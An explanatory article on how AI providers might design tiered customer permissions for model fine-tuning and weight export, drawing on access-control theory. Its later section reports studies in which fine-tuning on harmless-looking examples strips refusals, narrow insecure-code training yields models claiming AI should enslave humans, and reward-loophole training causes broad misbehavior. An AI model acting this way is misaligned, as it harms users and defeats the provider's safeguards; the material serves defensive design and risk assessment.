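# Designing Tiered Permissions for Model Customization with Access Control Principles

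## What model customization and access control are

Model customization means adapting an existing AI model to one organization's work. The company that holds the original model (the provider) lets another organization (the customer) change how the model behaves by writing instructions for it, training it further or, in some cases, taking a copy of it. Access control is an older branch of computer security that deals with which users may perform which actions on which stored resources. A provider needs both when it decides how much access to a model a customer should have.

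A hospital might want a model to draft discharge summaries and sort incoming patient messages the way its own staff would. It has years of clinical notes and a small data team. The provider's model was expensive to train and has safeguards (refusals, filters and monitoring) that limit harmful use. The provider must decide whether the hospital may upload its notes, choose how long the training runs, or keep the resulting model on its own machines. Each permission makes the model more useful to the hospital, but also gives the hospital, or anyone who breaks into its account, another way to do damage.

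### Ways to adapt a model

The lightest method, prompting, leaves the model unchanged. The hospital writes instructions, such as "use these headings" or "never guess a dose", into the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. Deleting the instructions removes the adaptation. Prompting is cheap and often good enough, but Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine* that it is not enough for every task.

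Heavier methods change the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new examples or rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the hospital supplies prompts paired with the answers it wants, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. This can require little data. Savage and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B, a small model with public weights, on 300 examples to distinguish urinary tract infections from a similar finding without symptoms. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, rose from 0.63 to 0.98.

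Preference training also uses examples of what the hospital does not want. Each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training makes the model more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. Savage and colleagues applied one such method, direct preference optimization, after supervised fine-tuning. It made no significant difference on the infection task. On the vaguer task of deciding whether a physician or a medical assistant should answer a patient's message, Llama3 scored 0.55 before fine-tuning, 0.58 after supervised fine-tuning, and 0.74 after preference training. The extra step took roughly two to four times as much computing time.

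With reinforcement fine-tuning the hospital need not write model answers at all. It supplies a reward function, a program that scores whatever the model produces. The loop, as AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* describes it for Amazon's cloud service, runs as follows: the model generates several responses to each prompt, the reward function scores them, and training shifts the model toward the high scorers until the data run out or the customer stops the job. In a worked example from OpenAI, half the score comes from an exact match on a short verdict and half from a second model's grade of the explanation. (The method is still on sale at AWS, but OpenAI will accept no new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.)

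A provider's reviewer can read a file of example answers to see what a customer is teaching a model. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a reward function instead, and the model produces the answers during training. The reviewer can see from the function only what the customer will reward.

Continued pretraining works on raw text, while supervised fine-tuning needs labelled examples of a task. AWS explains in *Customize models in Amazon Bedrock with your own data* that, for continued pretraining, the customer supplies unlabelled data and the model learns from it much as it did in its original training. These datasets can be too large for a reviewer to read. The training data for *EHRAdapt* (2026) came from the records of about 4 million Kaiser Permanente patients and contained some 721 million items for the model to predict in each pass.

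At the highest level of control, the hospital holds the weights. It can then run every method above with any settings, remove safeguards, and do all of this out of the provider's sight. Holding the weights is a form of custody, not a training method, so the order of rising control is only rough. A hospital could do continued pretraining on a provider's servers without ever receiving the weights, or run one tiny supervised job and take the weights away. Thinking Machines, whose Tinker service trains models with public weights, lets customers download what they have trained.

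Much fine-tuning leaves the original weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual method is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Clinical Assessment of Fine-Tuned Open-Source LLMs in Cardiology* used a variant of LoRA to train a model to write discharge summaries. Suppose one layer of a model is a table W of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. LoRA freezes W and learns two smaller tables, B (4,096 by 16) and A (16 by 4,096), so that the adapted layer uses W + BA. Together, B and A contain 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1 percent of the 16.8 million in W. An adapter does little without the weights it was trained with, so a provider could share an adapter without releasing the model.

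A checkpoint is a saved state of a model during or after training. Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints* lists three purposes for saving one: resuming training later, sampling from it (having it generate answers), and downloading it for use elsewhere. Each can be treated as a separate permission, since a customer who has one may not need the others.

Hyperparameters are the settings for training, such as the number of passes over the data or the size of the adapter. They determine how far a model can drift from the one the provider tested. The learning rate, for example, controls how far each training step moves the weights. Savage and colleagues tried four learning rates, from one hundred-thousandth down to one hundred-millionth.

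### Subjects, objects and the access matrix

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, calls the users and programs that act on a system its subjects, and the data, programs and devices they act on its objects. A right is permission for one operation on one kind of object. A year earlier Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, had arranged all three in a table, the access matrix. Each row belongs to a subject (Lampson's word is "domain"), each column to an object, and each cell lists the operations that the subject may perform on the object. For the hospital, part of the matrix might look like this:

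| | Clinical notes | Original weights | Adapted checkpoint | Training settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital data engineer | read, upload | | sample, delete | read, change |
| Hospital billing clerk | | | sample | |
| Training job | read | read | read, write | read |
| Provider's safety reviewer | | read | sample | read |

An empty cell means no access. The training job can read the original weights even though nobody at the hospital can, because programs are also subjects. Lampson wanted protection systems partly so that a company could sell a program that the buyer could call but not read. His example was a compiler sold by the number of statements compiled, and a hosted model priced by the word is sold on the same terms.

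The matrix also needs rules for changing it. Under Lampson's rules, the owner of an object may add rights to it in anyone's row, and a "copy flag" on a right determines whether its holder may pass it on. He left open whether an owner should be able to take a right back. Someone reading the matrix can easily overlook the rights to change it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains that finding out whether a person named O'Hara can reach a file means checking O'Hara's own access, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change them. A hospital engineer who cannot download a checkpoint but can edit the list of people who may download it can gain access by adding their own name.

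The billing clerk's row has a worse problem. The matrix governs operations on objects, but a trained model carries information from one object into another. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of a 9-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients, then prompted it with facts that various outsiders might know. Prompts with public demographics revealed almost nothing. But when prompts gave a patient's name and date of birth, the date of the latest visit, the clinician's name and the practice's location, 95.9 percent of the model's outputs reproduced training text word for word. Those outputs also separated patients with an abortion on record from similar patients without one, with a score of 0.91, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

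Billing staff routinely see all five of those facts. The clerk's right to sample the checkpoint therefore comes close to a right to read the notes, even though the cell for notes in the clerk's row is empty. The figures probably overstate leakage in ordinary cases, because Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to find an upper bound, and 36 percent of the matching text was boilerplate. But supervised fine-tuning also leaks data. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3 model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information in 10,000 responses.

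Hospitals can remove identifying details from notes before training, as *Building Patient Journeys in Hebrew* (2025) describes. Access control also offers an older safeguard. Saltzer and Schroeder describe ADEPT, a system that gave every new file the highest secrecy level of any data used to make it. By the same rule, a checkpoint would inherit the restrictions on the notes it was trained on, so a clerk who may not read the notes could not sample the model. This is stricter than well-cleaned data would need, but it is the better starting point because a hospital can relax the rule once it has tested for leaks.

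### The reference monitor

A matrix has no effect until a mechanism enforces it. Anderson's report calls for a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a subject to use an object against the list of what that subject may do. The report requires this mechanism to be tamperproof, to run on every access attempt, and to be small enough to analyse and test completely.

The report applies these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system on Honeywell computers of the period. The hardware served as a monitor of sorts by confining each user's program to its own region of memory. But programs called on the supervisor, the privileged core of the system, for tasks such as input and output, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check suspended. If the supervisor is counted as the monitor, then the monitor and its supporting software had 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many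 to verify, and test teams had already broken into it.

A training service can fail in the same way if the provider checks every request to train or sample but stores finished checkpoints in a folder that anyone with the link can open. Even if the checks work perfectly, someone with the link can copy the weights.

Anderson's panel worried mainly about malicious users with legitimate accounts, especially those who could write programs. It thought a secure system that only answered queries could be built with 1972 technology, provided the machine did nothing else, but that a secure system open to general programming could not. A customer who can train a model is more like the programmer than like the person typing queries. The comparison is loose, since prompts can be inventive too, but it is a fair reason to be more cautious about granting training rights than prompting rights.

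A reference monitor only checks whether a user is permitted to run a training job. It relies on the provider to have already verified who each user is, including whether a user claiming to be a hospital is one. It also can't ensure that the resulting model is safe, because a permitted job may still produce a harmful model.

### Lists and capabilities

Most cells in a real matrix are empty, so storing the whole table would be wasteful. Systems store it in pieces instead. Cut by column, it gives each object an access control list: the checkpoint carries the names of everyone who may use it, and how. Cut by row, it gives each subject a set of capabilities, unforgeable tickets that each name an object and what the holder may do with it. (Readers who go back to Lampson will find him attaching the "column" to the domain. By his own labels it has to be the row.)

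Saltzer and Schroeder compare the access control list to a shop clerk checking a register of credit customers, and the capability to a key that opens a lock. The clerk always knows who is buying but has to search the register at every purchase, which is slow. The lock opens immediately for anyone who has the key. Capabilities therefore suit heavy traffic, but they need machinery to prevent forgery and uncontrolled sharing, and they make it harder to establish afterwards who was accountable. A list makes it easy to see who can reach the checkpoint, while a set of capabilities makes it easy to see what a departing contractor could reach.

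According to Saltzer and Schroeder, most real systems use both lists and tickets. A guard at the entrance checks a list and issues temporary tickets that the mechanisms inside the system accept. In the hospital example, the engineer signs in, the provider looks up her rights, and her training job receives a short-lived ticket for one set of notes and one output checkpoint. Keeping the list and the tickets consistent is difficult. If the provider removes the engineer from the list while her job is running, the ticket still works unless something cancels it.

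### Six principles for the design

Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles based on experience, because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. They meant the principles as warnings, not absolute rules, so a design that breaks one should be reviewed again. Six of the principles apply directly to model customization.

- Least privilege means that every program and every user works with the smallest set of rights the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a right. The hospital's training job can read the discharge notes it trains on, but not the psychiatric files stored beside them.
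- Fail-safe defaults start from no access and add permissions. An error in a list of permissions usually locks out someone who complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets someone in and may go unnoticed. When the provider introduces a new hyperparameter, no customer can change it until the provider grants that right.
- Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier answer. The provider checks the hospital's right to sample a checkpoint at each request, not just on the day the training finished.
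- Separation of privilege puts two locks on the door and gives the keys to different people, so that no single deception or breach of trust is enough. Exporting weights takes approval from both the hospital's security officer and a reviewer at the provider.
- Economy of mechanism keeps the protective part small and simple. Unwanted ways in do not show up in normal use, so people have to find them by inspection, and they can only inspect something of manageable size. One gate handles every kind of training job, instead of a separate gate for each method.
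- Psychological acceptability means that the controls match how people already think about what they are protecting, so that they use them correctly out of habit. The engineer chooses "train on these notes, let these physicians use the result" and never sees forty switches.

These principles can conflict. Strict least privilege would give each customer a custom set of narrow rights, such as access to one checkpoint, a limited range of learning rates, and permission to sample from the model but not download it. Economy of mechanism and psychological acceptability both favor a small set of options that reviewers can check and engineers can understand. Tiers, which are named bundles of rights with conditions for holding them, are a compromise. They are less precise than custom rights, so almost every customer in a tier will hold some right it does not need. A provider designing tiers therefore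 has to know which unneeded rights are harmless and which would be dangerous if misused.

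## Listing the rights a customer could be given

Fine-tuning services differ widely in what they let customers do. A hospital that tunes one of Google's Gemini models chooses three numbers, then sends requests to the tuned model on Google's servers. The same hospital could use Tinker to write its own training procedure and download the weights. Promises of ownership don't establish which rights a customer has. OpenAI told customers in *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) that tuned models "remain entirely under your control", but the operations that customers could request, as listed in OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, do not include downloading a model.

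A provider therefore has to split "customization" into separate rights before it defines any tiers. The test, used earlier for checkpoints, is whether a customer could need one permission without another. The table applies this test to services as of late 2026. A customer gets preset values, text-only output and fixed safeguards when the provider grants nothing further in those groups.

| Group | Right | What the customer may do | Example |
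|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sample | Have a checkpoint generate answers | Tuned Gemini models, on Google's servers |
| | Train | Change a checkpoint's weights | Early Nova checkpoints, in Amazon's Nova Forge |
| | Save | Store the current state as a checkpoint | Tinker, whenever the customer's code asks |
| | Copy | Duplicate a checkpoint inside the provider's system | No such operation at OpenAI, only permissions on each checkpoint |
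| | Merge | Combine several adapters in one model | Not available for Nova |
| | Export | Take the weights away | Tinker allows it; Amazon's Restricted Model Packages prevent it |
| Data | Upload | Train on its own examples | Gemini, Nova Forge, Tinker |
| | Mix with provider data | Blend its examples with the provider's | Nova Forge |
| | Supply rewards | Write the program that scores answers | OpenAI, Gemini, Nova Forge |
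| Training settings | Preset values | Run a job on the provider's defaults | OpenAI's "auto" option |
| | Bounded values | Change a few settings that the provider lists | Gemini: passes over the data, adapter size, learning-rate multiplier |
| | Own loss function | Define the number that training makes smaller | Tinker |
| | Own training loop | Decide each training step in its own code | Tinker, Amazon's training sessions |
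| Outputs | Text only | Read the model's answers | OpenAI's graders, which score the text of an answer |
| | Token probabilities | Also see how probable the model found each word or word fragment | Tinker's custom loss functions |
| Safeguards | Fixed | Use the model with all the provider's controls in place | Nova's child-safety and privacy controls |
| | Adjustable | Loosen some controls after approval | Nova's content moderation, Gemini's cybersecurity variants |

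### Rights over the weights

A right to train has to specify which checkpoint it covers. Most services start the customer from a finished model. Nova Forge, AWS's service for building on Amazon's Nova models, also offers checkpoints from earlier in training. According to AWS's *Your Data, Optimized Models for your business at lower costs*, a pretraining checkpoint learns a new field best and suits customers with large amounts of raw text, while a checkpoint from the middle of training suits those with less. The hospital could teach a finished assistant the format of a discharge summary, or train an earlier checkpoint on years of notes.

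Services also differ in who decides when to save a checkpoint. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* explains that OpenAI saved one after every pass over the data and kept the last three, so that a customer could go back to an earlier one if the model began to memorize its examples. In Tinker, the customer's code decides when to save. Every saved checkpoint is another object in the access matrix. If the hospital restricts the final checkpoint but not the two before it, nearly the same model remains unrestricted.

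Copying a checkpoint is different from sharing it. OpenAI let customers create and delete permissions on a checkpoint, which changes who can use it but leaves only one object to protect. A copy is a second object with its own permissions, and it still exists after someone deletes the original.

Merging puts several adapters into one model. In the earlier LoRA notation, a layer with two merged adapters is W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. A provider that has tested each adapter alone has not tested the combined model. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* rules out merging for Nova. AWS presents this as a missing feature, though it would make sense as a security measure.

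Export gives the customer a copy of the weights that the provider no longer controls. Thinking Machines permits it, so customers can run a trained model with any hosting company. Amazon prevents it for some models by keeping them in storage that AWS describes in *Restricted Model Packages*. After training, the customer receives an identifier for the new model and can use it within authorized AWS services, for instance to run an evaluation, but cannot download, export or view the files. AWS planned to let customers start further training jobs from such a package in the third quarter of 2026. It creates these packages only after multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks that take several exchanges, so they don't cover every Nova job.

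Whether customized weights go into restricted storage depends on the model as well as the method. AWS's *Training job submission* calls for restricted storage when the customer picks a Nova model. For open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), AWS's *Model customization on Amazon SageMaker AI* says that customers own and control the weights they produce.

Blocking downloads would achieve little if customers could log in to the machine that holds the weights during training. AWS also bars such logins for Nova, and for this restriction it does cite security controls.

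Product labels can mislead about which right a customer gets. The form in Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has a switch called "Export last checkpoint only", which sounds like a download. But the finished job returns an endpoint, an address on Google's servers where the customer can send requests, which is a right to sample under the table's definitions.

### Rights over data and rewards

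Uploading examples is the most widely available right, and a customer doesn't need many examples to use it. OpenAI accepted files with as few as 10, and Google recommends at least 100 to 500.

Mixing exists because a model trained only on hospital notes can lose general skills such as reasoning. To counter this, AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* lets customers blend their data with Amazon's at every stage of training. In principle, a provider can grant the right to mix data without the right to read it, because the training job can read the provider's data on the customer's behalf, much as Lampson's buyer could call a compiler without seeing its code.

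Specifying a reward can be as simple as filling in a form or as involved as writing a program. According to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, a customer's grader can test for matching text, measure how similar an answer is to a reference, get a score from another model, or run a Python script, and a formula can combine several of these. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a similar choice for Gemini, in preview, with rewards from Python code or from a model.

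OpenAI holds the code for its customer's script because the script is part of the job request. Nova Forge lets the customer keep the code by running the reward function in the customer's own environment, where Amazon's training system calls it over the network. AWS suggests this for physics simulators, robotics tests and internal systems that check code. The hospital could use it to score draft summaries against its live records system without uploading that system's software to Amazon. Amazon would then see the scores but not the rules behind them, so a reviewer would have less to examine than with a Python script.

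### Rights over training settings

The smallest right over training settings is to run a job on the provider's defaults. The next is to set a few numbers. For supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI let customers set the number of passes over the data, the batch size (how many examples go into each update), and a multiplier on the learning rate. Preference training added a fourth setting, beta, which controls how heavily training penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model. Reinforcement fine-tuning had seven settings, including the amount of computing used to explore different answers. Google lets customers change three settings for Gemini and advises keeping the defaults on the first job.

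OpenAI and Google both let the customer set a multiplier on the provider's learning rate instead of the learning rate itself. Neither OpenAI's reference nor Google's guide gives a permitted range for the multiplier. A provider that wants to limit customers to a range of values should state the range in the grant, for example a multiplier between 0.5 and 2. It should also consider what each setting does before letting customers change it. Beta, for instance, helps limit how far training can move the model, so a customer who controls beta can loosen that limit.

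The right to supply a custom loss function is a much larger grant. The loss is a number computed from the model's predictions, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* gives the example of a multiple-choice question on which a customer might instead want the model to prefer "B" to "A", "C" and "D", whatever probability it gives to all other text.

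Tinker supports this without receiving the customer's function. It works through tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads and writes) and their log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the logarithm of its probability, so it is 0 for a certain token and more negative for less likely ones.

1. The customer sends examples to Tinker's servers, which run the model and return the log-probability of each target token.
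2. The customer's own machine computes the loss from those values, along with how fast the loss changes as each value changes.
3. The customer sends these rates back. The servers multiply each log-probability by its rate, add up the results, and train on the sum.

Suppose two tokens have log-probabilities of −1 and −3, and the customer's loss is the sum of their squares, which is 10. The loss changes at a rate of 2 × (−1) = −2 with the first value and 2 × (−3) = −6 with the second. The servers receive only −2 and −6, and train on −2ℓ₁ − 6ℓ₂, where ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the two log-probabilities. By the chain rule, training on this sum changes every weight exactly as the original loss would. The method needs 1.5 times as much computation as a built-in loss and can take up to three times as long.

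Thinking Machines can therefore see the examples and a column of numbers, but not the customer's formula. A reviewer would have to infer the purpose of the training from the examples and numbers. Fireworks AI, another company that rents out training, divides the work the same way.

A customer could also be given the right to write the training loop, which controls the whole sequence of training steps, while a loss function governs only one step. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions: *sample* generates text, *forward_backward* calculates how each weight should change, *optim_step* makes the change, and *save_state* stores the result. The customer's program can call them in any order. For example, it could sample eight draft summaries, score them, train on the scores, and switch to a different reward after an hour. Tinker offers this on open-weight models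 with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters (weights), including Thinking Machines' own Inkling. It also has roles for dividing access among a customer's staff.

The provider can approve the complete plan for a job with preset or bounded values before training starts. A custom loop may not have a complete plan at that point, because the customer's code can set each step based on the results of the previous one. In that case, the provider can only judge each call as it comes in.

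Amazon now sells the same kind of access. In its "training sessions", a customer's code calls three of the same four functions by the same names, and the customer's machine computes the loss. AWS names GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as one of the models for the service. OpenAI is closing its own simpler service, but a customer can write its own training loop for this model at Amazon.

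### Rights over outputs and safeguards

Customers who write custom loss functions the way Tinker does must have access to token probabilities, because the functions take them as input. A provider that wanted to allow custom losses but withhold probabilities would have to run the customer's code on its own servers and limit what the code could return. The provider could then read that code, which some customers would dislike.

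AWS lets approved customers loosen some of the safeguards on its Nova models. *Amazon Nova Lite and Pro Customizable Content Moderation Settings* describes two main controls on what these models produce: training that aligns the model with Amazon's rules, and a second model that checks its answers. The rules cover four areas. Safety includes weapons, dangerous activities and controlled substances; sensitive content includes profanity, nudity and bullying; fairness covers bias and culture; and security covers malware. A customer with an approved business use can have the controls loosened for security alone, for the other three areas together, or for all four. Protections for children and for privacy always stay on.

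These bundles are wider than some customers need. For example, a company that screens online comments might want the model to repeat profanity, but the smallest setting that allows this also loosens the controls on weapons and controlled substances. Any tiered scheme is imprecise in this way, and Amazon accepts that in order to have only three options to review.

Google adjusts safeguards by offering separate models. On 23 November 2026, Google Cloud released a "cyber-permissive" variant of Gemini 4 Neon for defensive security work, available only to customers on its Fairwind Program's approved list. OpenAI kept its safeguards for tuned models fixed. It continuously ran automated safety tests on the models and monitored their use.

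The starting checkpoint can also affect safeguards. If part of Nova's protection comes from alignment training, a pretraining checkpoint presumably lacks most of that protection. AWS supplies a toolkit for aligning the model during customization, but whoever grants access to an early checkpoint should still consider safeguards as well as training.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026, it barred organizations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July, it cut off organizations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will lose the right to start new fine-tuning jobs.

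The right to sample a tuned OpenAI model lasts only until OpenAI retires the base model, which the customer does not control. For many customers that will be soon, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down on 14 January 2027. A hospital that tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of that month will have little more than a week to use the result, unless OpenAI agrees to sell it dedicated capacity.

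OpenAI's stated reason for the shutdown is that it is seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning. It told developers in an email, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), that this is because newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better, and "Prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster".

This is plausible, but falling demand is weak evidence that fine-tuning has stopped being useful, because OpenAI's customers could not tune its best models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, one developer pointed out that supervised fine-tuning covered only GPT-4.1 variants and reinforcement fine-tuning only o4-mini. A customer may well prefer prompting a new model to tuning an old one, even if tuning the new one would have worked better still. Another developer guessed that OpenAI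 was short of computing power, which would fit with retiring a costly service.

The outside experts Sawers quotes mostly agree with OpenAI. Rinat Abdullin, who founded the AI consultancy BitGN, argues that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both sellers and users. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, thinks the market has split, with a few companies such as Cursor and Cognition training models more than ever while everyone else works on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. Sawers writes for Tessl, which also sells products for that surrounding work, so both Tessl and Arize have a commercial interest in this account.

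Microsoft moved in the opposite direction in February 2026, when it extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for existing customers of its Foundry platform. A customer's rights over the same model can therefore depend on which company sells access to it. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, reports hundreds of customers and trillions of tokens. That is a small group making heavy use of the models, roughly as Voss describes. Microsoft does its fine-tuning with LoRA adapters.

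Google made supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash generally available on 20 November 2026. It also offers preference tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the tuned model goes to an endpoint in the customer's project, and Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes the same arrangement for reinforcement fine-tuning.

Anthropic's position is less clear. Sawers reported in May 2026 that businesses could still fine-tune its Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, but did not say which ones. AWS's newer customization agent in SageMaker, a separate service, can compare a customer's own model with Claude and GPT models, but it fine-tunes only open-weight models.

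OpenAI's closure therefore seems to have been a commercial decision about its own products. The email Sawers quotes gives cost and convenience as reasons and does not mention misuse, so other providers should not take the closure as a sign that OpenAI found fine-tuning too dangerous to sell.

### Control without a copy

Amazon's services let customers control much of a model's training without possessing the weights. A Nova customer who uses multi-turn reinforcement learning supplies the prompts and the environment in which the model acts, but receives an identifier for the trained model instead of a file containing its weights. Tinker permits the opposite case, in which a customer runs one small training job and then downloads the weights.

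Providers allow less when they have more to lose. Tinker's base models already have public weights, so Thinking Machines reveals no secret by letting customers export adapters for them. Amazon would be giving away a proprietary model if it allowed exports. A provider in Amazon's position can still sell deep control over training if it keeps the model files.

Other rights are harder to separate, because granting one hands over another:

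- Export brings nearly everything in the table with it, even token probabilities. The main exception is mixing with the provider's data.
- A loss function on the customer's machine brings token probabilities, at least for the text that the customer submits.
- A reward function in the customer's environment lets the customer read answers from a model that is still in training and that nobody has tested.
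- Sampling brings a weak form of copying. OpenAI's own guide describes how to collect a large model's answers and train a smaller one on them.

For its discharge summaries, the hospital could manage with the rights to upload notes, supply a reward function, change a few bounded settings, and sample the resulting model's output as text, with safeguards it couldn't change. If its lawyers insisted that patient data never leave the hospital's own machines, it would need the right to export the model, and by granting that, the provider would grant almost every other right too.

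## Judging the harm each right makes possible

A provider should not grant the right to upload notes and the right to export weights on the same terms, even though each is a single line in the table of rights. It can compare rights by asking four questions about each.

1. How bad is the worst use?
2. How likely is someone to notice it?
3. Can the provider undo it?
4. Does it become worse in combination with another right?

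The first question is about the worst use because most customers are honest, so the average harm from almost any right is close to zero. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) similarly argues that fine-tuning methods should limit how often safety gets worse, rather than the average loss of safety. The second and third questions matter because a bad outcome that the provider catches in an hour and reverses does less damage than a milder one that goes unnoticed for a year.

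The fourth question takes the most work because the 17 rights listed earlier make 136 pairs. A reviewer can quickly rule out on paper the many pairs that are harmless or impossible, but the rest need thought.

Each harm rating applies to a right over one particular model. The right to train a weak model that only drafts letters is less dangerous than the right to train a model that could help someone make a weapon. The provider therefore has to rate each right again whenever it offers a new model.

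### Training data

Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that training on a few harmful examples could remove a model's refusals, and that even harmless data could weaken them. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, measured both effects on Llama-2-7B-Chat, an older open-weight model from Meta. They sent it 330 harmful requests after each kind of training, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 (safest) to 5.

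| Training data | Harmfulness score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.18 |
| All of Alpaca, a harmless general dataset | 1.38 |
| All of Dolly, another harmless general dataset | 1.61 |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 3.55 |
| 100 harmless-looking examples from Alpaca, chosen for their effect | 3.47 |
| 100 harmless-looking examples from Dolly, chosen for their effect | 3.71 |

Training this model on ordinary data would have made it slightly less safe, but a dishonest customer could have removed most of its safety with examples that look innocent. The two moderation tools that Guan and colleagues tried flagged few of these examples. A provider that only scans uploads for harmful text would miss this misuse, so it also has to test the finished model.

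Accidental damage can be much larger than it was here. In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), training Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples cut its safety score from about 5.0 to below 1.0. The score fell only to 4.0 while the weights made most of their movement in a harmful direction, then collapsed even though the weights were moving more slowly. A provider that tested the model partway through such a job could easily conclude that nothing was wrong.

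Several years of work have not solved the problem. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on an ordinary task and recorded an unsafe-response score of 53.84, averaged over four kinds of harmful prompting. Freezing half the weights during training reduced the score to 18.43. Their own method, which first rewrites the weights to make the safety-related part easier to isolate, reduced it to 14.67 with only a tenth of the weights frozen. This is a large improvement, but the model still gave unsafe answers.

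Customers are unlikely to notice any of this. A hospital will check whether its discharge summaries are accurate, but it has little reason to check whether the model still refuses to help someone commit a poisoning. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues think that most well-meaning developers are probably unaware that fine-tuning has made their models less safe.

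One common remedy is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. In *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically when this makes the model worse at the customer's task. The two sets of examples conflict where the same kinds of prompt occur in both but call for different answers. The larger the overlap, the more of the customer's task the model may fail to learn. In a test that used general text in place of safety data, performance suffered least on a coding dataset, because it had little in common with that text. The hospital's data is more likely to conflict, because a question about a lethal dose could appear in its notes with an answer and in the provider's safety data with a refusal.

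The right to supply rewards may be somewhat safer than the right to supply answers. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, a paper from Amazon, reports that reinforcement learning preserved a model's safeguards when the rewards were based on answers a program could check, such as solutions to mathematical problems. Amazon sells this kind of training, and a customer could supply a harmful reward function. Other researchers have produced broad misbehavior by rewarding models for exploiting loopholes in their tasks. The Amazon result is a reason to give checkable rewards a lower risk rating, but it does not cover every reward function a customer might write.

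### Narrow training that spreads

A model can also learn something much broader than its examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also told people that AI should enslave humans and gave harmful advice in reply to everyday questions. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, 20 percent of its answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile to people), compared with none from the original GPT-4o. For GPT-4.1 fine-tuned the same way, the figure was about 50 percent. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

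In their controls, Betley and colleagues did not see the effect when they trained the model on secure code, or when they trained it on the same insecure code but had the user in each example ask for it, for instance for a security class. They infer that the model picks up on the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. A reviewer who looks only at the answers in a customer's file would therefore miss part of what determines how the training affects the model.

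These models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a provider that tested only refusals would probably have passed them. A reviewer could also read every line of a harmful training file and find nothing to object to. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that training on lists of numbers written by a misaligned model could make another model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations.

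The largest recent comparison is *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), which covers 8 open-weight models and 13 training datasets. For each of eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and dangerous advice, it measures how far training moved the model from its starting rate towards the worst possible rate:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

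If a model deceives in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent after, the shift is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Domingues and colleagues excluded test prompts from the same field as the training data, because a model trained on bad medical advice will naturally give more of it. Averaged over all the datasets, the models differed enormously:

| Model | Average shift |
|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
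| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

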